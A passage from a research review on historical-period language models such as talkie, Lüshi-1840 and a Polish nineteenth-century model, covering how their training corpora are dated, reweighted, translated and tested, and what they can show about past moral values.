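Part of the agreement between the Chinese and American models may therefore come from developers training them to behave similarly at this later stage, rather than from similar training text. This is a reason to test both the base and conversational versions of a period model like talkie, whose developers used Claude to judge its answers. If an archive's effect appears in the base version but not in the conversational one, later training has hidden it.

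### A test of world history

Knowledge of the past is easier to score than values. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024 using Seshat, a database of about 600 past societies. Each question asked whether something such as writing was present in a given society and period. The possible answers were present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, with the last two used where historians can only infer the answer.

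The researchers averaged accuracy across the four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The models' overall scores ranged from 33.6% to 46.0%. The table gives percentages for the four models the researchers examined most closely.

| Region | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini-1.5-flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latin America | 49.2 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 39.2 |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7 | 45.3 | 41.5 | 40.6 |
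| North America | 46.3 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 40.9 |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 38.6 |
| East and Southeast Asia | 44.7 | 44.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 |
| Europe | 44.4 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6 | 40.8 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| Oceania | 38.0 | 40.5 | 37.3 | 32.8 |

Europe ranks sixth of eight regions for three of these models, lower than expected if models know more about regions with more training text. The low scores for sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania fit that expectation better. The questions may be harder for some regions than others, so the table can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from training text.

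Seshat's researchers relied mainly on scholarship in English. A model could therefore score well on South Asia by training on modern historians' work in English, without any text by a South Asian writer of the period. That training might be enough to answer whether a kingdom had judges, but not to describe how its jurists argued about slavery. Scores on religion and normative ideology, the category closest to moral history, were below the overall average for all four models, at 33.6% to 42.8%.

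No one seems to have rerun the HiST-LLM test with current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's online table of *HiST-LLM* results lists only seven models. Newer tests cover narrower subjects. According to *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), models did worse on non-Anglophone history, including French history, in a 2025 benchmark.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) uses material from the Chinese imperial examinations. On one of its measures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.9, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 10.8 and Meta's Llama-4-Scout scored 2.7. The researchers attribute the gap to training on Chinese text. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also among the best, at nearly 30, so general ability matters too.

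### Conversations with a model of 1930

The remaining experiment, by Yakura and colleagues, examined how historical models affect their users. Participants talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5, but their main task was to guess the model's responses to unfinished sentences adapted from old opinion polls, such as one about a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. They had up to three attempts to predict whether the model would call what each sentence described good or bad, and why.

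Before the game, participants in both groups thought people today valued kindness and honesty less than people did 100 years ago. This perceived decline disappeared in the talkie group, where the gap went from −0.80 to +0.07 points on a seven-point scale. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap barely changed, from −0.61 to −0.54. The difference between the groups' changes was 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Participants who talked to talkie were also more likely to say it had changed how they saw the past, but there was little evidence that they reconsidered their own values.

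Besides the 1930 cutoff, talkie's smaller size and different writing style could also have contributed to the result, as could the fact that only its group knew they were talking to a historical model. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing talkie with a modern model of the same design, which its developers also released. They measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

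A larger problem for studying archives is that the main question asked about "people about 100 years ago" without naming a country. Talkie's prepared answer on interracial marriage was that such marriages were unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". That view was common in English-language print of the time, but many people in 1930 would have rejected it, including many Black American and Indian writers. Participants may have revised their view of people everywhere after talking to a model trained on English-language print.

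The experiment compared two models, not two archives, so it can't show how much a wider archive would have changed participants' beliefs. Yakura and colleagues propose a design that could show this by continuing to train two copies of a 1930 model towards 1950, one on a record that includes the Second World War and one on a record without it.

Researchers could run the same experiment with two real archives, for example by training one copy of a model on British newspapers and another on English-language Indian newspapers from the same years. Both copies would start with the same knowledge, and both archives would be in English. If the copies' answers about colonial rule or caste then differed by more than answers vary between repeated training runs, the difference would come from the newspapers. Participants could talk to one copy or the other to test whether the choice of archive also changes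 what people believe about the past.

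## Attempts to date, reweight and extend the training text

Anyone building a Chinese or Arabic period model must first find out which texts come from the period. The open Chinese collections date texts by dynasty at best. Liu found that this can be misleading while building Lüshi-1840, a model meant to learn only from text written before 1840, the conventional start of modern history in Chinese scholarship. Its first training corpus effectively ended at 1644, nearly two centuries too early, but also contained twentieth-century writing.

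### Dating 14,934 Chinese books

For the first corpus, software dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. Some dynasty names are also surnames, so the software placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty (502–557). Books dated this way supplied half of the training text, while writing from the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) supplied about 1.5%.

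The model's output also showed that the training text contained late material. Liu prompted it with the Qing reign names in order, ending with Daoguang, the one in use in 1840. The model's top prediction was the first character of Xianfeng, which began in 1851.

Liu then rebuilt the corpus in five steps:

1. Four Buddhist and Daoist canons, with 5,291 texts, went in whole, without a date for each book.
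2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted the other 9,643 books by title, catalogue category, length and first 160 characters. It labelled each one as written before 1840, written later, a modern critical edition, or impossible to date.
3. Fixed rules dropped 50 of the accepted books, for example because they contained at least five late reign names or cited at least three modern scholars.
4. Software deleted single paragraphs that contained late reign names, Western-calendar years, publishers' names or the names of modern scholars. This removed 0.16% of the text.
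5. Software dropped 1,388 books as duplicates because at least 70% of their sampled clauses also appeared in a larger book.

The final corpus has 12,262 books and 1.28 billion characters. Training the model, which has 983 million parameters, took 21 hours on one processor.

Liu checked the result by searching for signs of text written after 1840 that the cleaning rules had not used. Liu found 14 dates from 1841 to 1850, 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, and 15 notes by Japanese copyists and editors from 1841 to 1928. At least four whole books may also date from after 1840.

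Those four books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, but one of them is *Suhua qingtan*, a collection of moral tales from Guangdong printed in 1870. A tiny amount of late text can matter if it belongs to the genre that a study of values would rely on.

Liu excluded 825 books that Claude could not date, which is probably a bigger problem for moral history. Liu notes that this biases the corpus against poorly documented genres. An anonymous songbook, for example, is harder to date than an official's collected works. Some of the excluded books might be datable with existing databases of Chinese authors' dates, which the project did not use.

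### A model's period follows its sources

Liu also tested whether the model has less knowledge of events after 1840 by measuring *surprisal*, which is how badly a model predicts a text, in bits per character. Surprisal should be higher for text about events of which the model has no record. The test text was a set of annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927, which narrate the years from 1645 to 1911 in order.

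Some years may be harder to predict for any model, so Liu divided by the surprisal of a modern one:

r = bits per character for Lüshi-1840 ÷ bits per character for the modern model

The value of r was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, so it rose by a factor of 1.38 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). When Liu compared modern models with one another in the same way, the factor was about 1.00.

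The rise was gradual and began too early. r had already risen to 1.04 in the 1820s, and it reached 1.20 in the 1840s and 1.31 in the 1850s. This happened because the court chronicles in the corpus stop at 1820. Officials did not finish the next reign's chronicle until 1856, so a corpus of text written before 1840 cannot include it.

A controlled comparison supports this explanation. Liu trained three smaller models of the same design on different corpora:

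| Corpus | Rise in r from before 1820 to after 1840 |
|---|---:|
| Without books labelled Qing | 1.09 |
| Up to 1840 | 1.33 |
| Up to 1840, plus later court records and some other books | 1.16 |

The additions to the third corpus came to only 2.7% of its size, and more than half of them were court records. The additions removed about half of the excess. The second and third models performed almost identically on every decade before the 1820s and diverged from the 1820s on, when the added records begin. A packing error provided another check, because one version of the third corpus was accidentally missing the records for 1821 to 1861. The model trained on that version did worse on the 1820s to 1850s and on no other decades.

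The first model's figure is low even though it had the least text about the Qing. It did poorly on the whole of the Qing annals, before 1840 as well as after, so its performance had little room to worsen.

A model's apparent period therefore depends on its training sources, and the year in its name can be a poor guide. If the second and third models gave different answers about the duties of a widow, for example, much of the difference could reflect what the court chose to record in those reigns, even though it would look like a change in Chinese values during the late Qing.

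The test is also not sensitive enough to confirm that a corpus is clean. The wrongly dated first model showed a rise of 1.09 despite its late material, and Liu reports that none of the tests would have detected the residue the searches found.

### Dating Arabic text by its language

When a catalogue gives no date for a text, software can try to infer one from the wording. Alhathloul and Ahmad trained small neural networks to identify the era of samples of up to 100 words from OpenITI, the main open Arabic corpus. The results depend heavily on whether the training data included other text by the same authors. The table gives accuracy in percent for their simpler type of network, which usually did best.

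| Choice | Guessing | Unfamiliar authors | Familiar authors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical or modern | 50.0 | 67.4 | 82.9 |
| Three eras | 33.3 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Five literary eras | 20.0 | 43.6 | 65.8 |
| Eight 200-year periods | 12.5 | 32.9 | 51.1 |
| Fifteen centuries | 6.7 | 20.3 | 39.9 |

The column for unfamiliar authors is the relevant one, because a text with a known author seldom needs this kind of dating. Software that picks the wrong century four times out of five can't be used to trace moral change, although most of its mistakes fall in neighbouring periods. Poetry was easier to date, with 65% accuracy across a slightly different set of five eras. These figures are closer to the lowest accuracy to expect than the highest, because a whole book offers far more evidence than 100 words and current language models are much stronger than these networks.

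Better software would still reproduce errors in the dates it learns from. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) makes this point about Greek papyri, which scholars often assign to a century by their handwriting. A model trained on those dates learns to reproduce the scholars' judgement. OpenITI's dates have a similar limitation, since they record when an author died rather than when the text was written.

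Dating by language is especially risky for research on values because the reasoning can become circular. If a jurist in 1650 condemned a form of enslavement in terms that became common only around 1850, the software would tend to date the opinion to around 1850. The trajectory would then lose evidence of early dissent, and moral change would look more orderly than it was. Researchers could reduce the problem by hiding moral words from the dating software, though dissenters may have written unusually in other ways too.

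### Polish from scanned newspapers

Many historical Polish texts have been scanned, but few have been carefully prepared. The largest annotated corpus of Polish from 1830 to 1918 had about a million words. Kocur (2026), working alone on *Wieszcz-XIX*, collected 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918, nearly all from scans on the Internet Archive, and trained three small models on one rented processor for about $104. Luo and colleagues had roughly eight times as many tokens for their English model of 1913.

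Some of the scans had wrong dates. To find them, Kocur searched for words such as "Hitler", which appeared in 331 documents, and for years after 1918. Many of these years appeared in correctly dated documents. For example, an encyclopedia's "1989" was a misreading of 1289, and an article from 1908 discussed a loan that would run until 1968. After ruling out such cases, Kocur removed 3,733 documents, including duplicates, or about 2.5% of the text.

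Translations were harder to catch because a library of transcribed literature had filed them under the period of the original work. Some twentieth-century translators' wording therefore remained in the corpus as if it were older Polish. Kocur estimates that late text from this library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus.

Nearly four fifths of the text comes from a single digital library in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Such a mix of sources can create a false trend, as a difference in spelling shows. Polish writers could end many words in either *-cya* or the newer *-cja*. The newer form appears in 52% of cases in print from the Russian Empire, 24% from Austria-Hungary and 7% from the German Empire. Even within one city, Lwów, one newspaper used it in 5% of cases and another in 98%.

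Kocur found that the apparent change in spelling over time depends on which newspapers the corpus includes from each decade. Newspapers surely differed at least as much in their moral vocabulary, so an apparent change in morals could have the same cause. Researchers can test for this by tracking individual newspapers over time, but only if the corpus records the source of each text.

The models reproduce prejudices of their period, including antisemitism. The largest one mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4% of its continuations of neutral openings. Kocur read 32 of these passages and judged three to be prejudiced, too few for a reliable rate. Five modern language models then scored a similar set of passages using the same written criterion, and the rates of prejudice they found differed by a factor of 6.3. Projects that rely on one modern model to rate the values in old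 text, as ProgressGym did with GPT-4, may therefore get results that depend heavily on which model they use.

The low cost of training is encouraging for other languages, but training was the last step in a long process. Polish libraries had already scanned hundreds of thousands of items, and ordinary software can read the Latin letters in them. Even so, Kocur could not reconstruct nine of 20 sampled passages because the software had scrambled the columns.

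### Reweighting and repeating scarce texts

After dating the texts, a researcher can change how much each one counts. In *Common Library 1.0*, Riddell, Bassett and colleagues (2019) selected 75 Victorian novels whose shares by year and author's gender match those in a bibliography of 15,322 records. This small corpus can represent Victorian novels in these two respects because the bibliography describes the whole population. Shanghai Library's joint catalogue is a rough equivalent for Chinese. No comparable list exists for Arabic, so nobody knows what a balanced Arabic corpus should contain.

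*Inferring Cultural Landscapes with the Inverse Ising Model* (2022), a paper on statistical models of how cultural traits fit together, explains that unequal sampling, if left uncorrected, makes the better-documented cultures look more stable and more natural. A model trained mainly on English might learn that the values English writers combined belong together, and treat other combinations as unstable. The paper suggests using archival records or field reports to estimate how many groups are missing, then reweighting the others to compensate.

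Heavy weights also leave a small effective sample. *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016), a paper on survey statistics, discusses capping the largest weights and merging small groups as remedies. Merging Hausa with Arabic texts, for example, would make the average more stable but hide any difference between them.

Reweighting languages doesn't correct for differences in genre, either. *hmBERT* (2022) describes a model trained on historical English books and on historical newspapers in four other European languages. Even if the languages had been perfectly balanced, a comparison between English and German would still partly have been a comparison between books and newspapers.

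The simplest way to reweight a language model's training text is oversampling, or showing the model some texts more often. For Lüshi-1840, Liu repeated texts from before the Han dynasty up to 2.5 times and halved the share of the religious canons. Liu had no comparison model without these changes, so their effect is unknown.

The early texts include the Confucian classics, and repeating them presumably makes an "1840" model's outlook more orthodox and more ancient. This might distort the model or improve it. Educated people in 1840 had memorized the classics, so a corpus that matches what they read should give those books more weight than one that matches what people wrote.

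Kocur found that a second pass through the whole Polish corpus improved prediction of unseen text about half as much as moving to the next larger model. The gap between performance on training text and on unseen text was widest for the largest model, which suggests that it memorized more. Repetition can therefore help a model learn a language from limited text, but it does not add opinions that the text lacks.

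### Translation

Translation can make a neglected archive available quickly. *HERIT* (2026) presents a model that translates Hanja, the Chinese characters in which Korean officials kept their records, into English. It translated 2.09 million court documents in 94.6 hours on eight processors, and its developers have released the translations. They trained it first on machine-generated examples and then on the work of human translators, so that its English would match their style.

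That style is useful to readers but risky as evidence. As with ProgressGym's texts, putting writing from several centuries into one modern language can hide changes in meaning. The model might also choose different English words for a term whose meaning stayed the same. Researchers should measure a moral trajectory in the original text where possible, using the translations as a guide if they can't read Hanja.

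*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) offers the most encouraging evidence. Claude translated about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish for roughly $200. People had already labelled the posts for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Software recovered these labels from the Polish nearly as well as from the English, scoring 0.01 to 0.02 lower on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

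However, the experiment started with modern English posts and English labels, so it shows that moral distinctions made by readers of English can survive translation into Polish. Historians usually need to know whether distinctions made by Chinese or Arabic writers survive translation into English. To test that, specialists would have to label old passages in the original language, using categories from the tradition itself, and then check whether the labels still apply after translation.

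The loss appears to vary by language. *One Model, Many Morals* translated an English moral dictionary into five languages and back. Average similarity was 0.81 for Hindi, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68 for Arabic. Some of the gap may come from weaker translation software rather than missing equivalents, but the Arabic word list would still be less faithful than the Hindi one.

Software can also alter the source text. *Adapting Multilingual Embedding Models to Historical Luxembourgish* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate old newspaper articles and reproduce each original sentence beside its translation. GPT-4o changed 1.4% of the original sentences, which the researchers corrected by hand. Ten of the 88 English translations they checked left out minor details. These results are good for news, but a similarly small omission from a moral text could obscure whether something is a duty or a recommendation.

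Some projects discard the old language altogether. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a small model kept reverting to modern Dutch after training on historical Dutch, so the researchers trained it on modern translations instead. This was reasonable for studying copyright and style, but in a study of values it would remove the wording that researchers want to compare.

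Old translations may be more valuable than new ones because they could provide direct evidence of moral ideas moving between traditions, with no modern English in between. Nehrdich and Keutzer matched 1.74 million sentence pairs across Sanskrit, Chinese and Tibetan, mainly from Buddhist literature. Many of the Chinese and Tibetan texts are translations that monks made more than a thousand years ago. A researcher could use them to see which Chinese words these translators chose for Sanskrit moral terms, and whether later translators chose differently.

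### Synthetic text

Synthetic text is text that a machine writes or translates to train another model. *Stoicheia* (2026) describes the clearest historical example. Its developers had about 361 million words of genuine Ancient Greek and added 676,000 passages, or 1.4 billion characters, that a model had translated from Latin. If a Greek word averages about six characters, more than a third of the combined text is machine-translated.

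The developers wanted a model that could restore damaged passages, parse sentences and analyse poetic metre, and extra grammatical Greek translated from Latin may help with these tasks. Using the same model to study Greek values would be dangerous, because the training text would present a Latin writer's opinion of marriage or slavery as Greek opinion. Greek and Latin writers would then seem to agree more than they did. The same problem would arise if developers added translations from English to a small Arabic or Sanskrit corpus.

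The project's developers also reprocessed old Internet Archive scans with a recognition model designed for Greek, which roughly quadrupled the usable text from those scans. This kind of work adds text by real authors, so it seems much more useful for moral history.

Evidence that synthetic text helps with Indian languages is weak so far and concerns modern text. *BhashaKritika* (2025) compares two versions of a small model, one trained further on the same web pages and the other on machine-written text. The second scored slightly higher on sentiment (0.499 against 0.491), general knowledge (0.236 against 0.235), cause and effect (0.512 against 0.509) and paraphrase (0.500 against 0.499). But all these scores are close to chance, so the comparison can't show that synthetic text is a good substitute.

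A passage that a model writes in 2026 in the style of 1750 is evidence of what the model associates with 1750. The passage will probably repeat the conventional opinions of the period, exaggerate some of them and omit the unusual ones. Training a second model on many such passages could produce a smooth, plausible moral trajectory that came mostly from the model that wrote them.

Researchers can try to detect synthetic text. Underwood and colleagues trained software to distinguish authentic English prose of 1831 to 1930 from passages that language models had written, paraphrased or continued. Similar software for Chinese or Arabic could screen a corpus before training, but it would judge only style, so a good imitation with invented opinions could go undetected. Labelling synthetic passages when creating them is simpler and more reliable, and it lets researchers train a second model without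 them to see whether the moral results change.

### No measured values from a non-European period model yet

Nobody seems to have used a non-European period model to measure values. Liu tested Lüshi-1840 on the annals, the courtesy names of historical people and a standard exam in classical Chinese. The model has no conversational version, so it can continue a text but can't answer a questionnaire. Liu found three other non-English models from outside Europe, all small community projects without papers. Two are Japanese, and the third was trained on Chinese texts catalogued as earlier than 1424. Its developer later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of those texts.

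Attempts to date, reweight and extend the training text are further along for English models. To prepare their experiment with talkie, Yakura and colleagues repeatedly sampled its answers to 12 moral questions to find its most common answer to each.

The closest Chinese work uses a different kind of model. Chen and colleagues applied their classical Chinese questionnaires to the writings of eleventh-century officials who argued over the reforms of the statesman Wang Anshi. A political scientist had already recorded the positions of 137 officials on the reforms, which provided a rare outside check. Officials whose writings scored higher on traditionalism and respect for authority supported the reforms less, with correlations of −0.44 and −0.47. The correlations were −0.28 and −0.31 on a cruder measure that covered more of the officials.

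These results suggest that software can detect real differences in values in classical Chinese. But they compare people in one political dispute, so they don't show how moral values changed over time. The model's developers also started from existing models and trained them further on moral texts without a cutoff year, so it isn't a period model.

The two Chinese projects could be combined with little extra work. Chen and colleagues have authentic classical quotations that express particular values, and Liu has models whose corpora end at different points in time. A researcher could measure the probability each model assigns to quotations for and against deference to authority, using pairs of similar length and style. To separate changes in values from changes in sources, the researcher would also need models trained on the same genre from each period, such as private letters or family rules.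 The main obstacle is still finding enough reliably dated texts of this kind.
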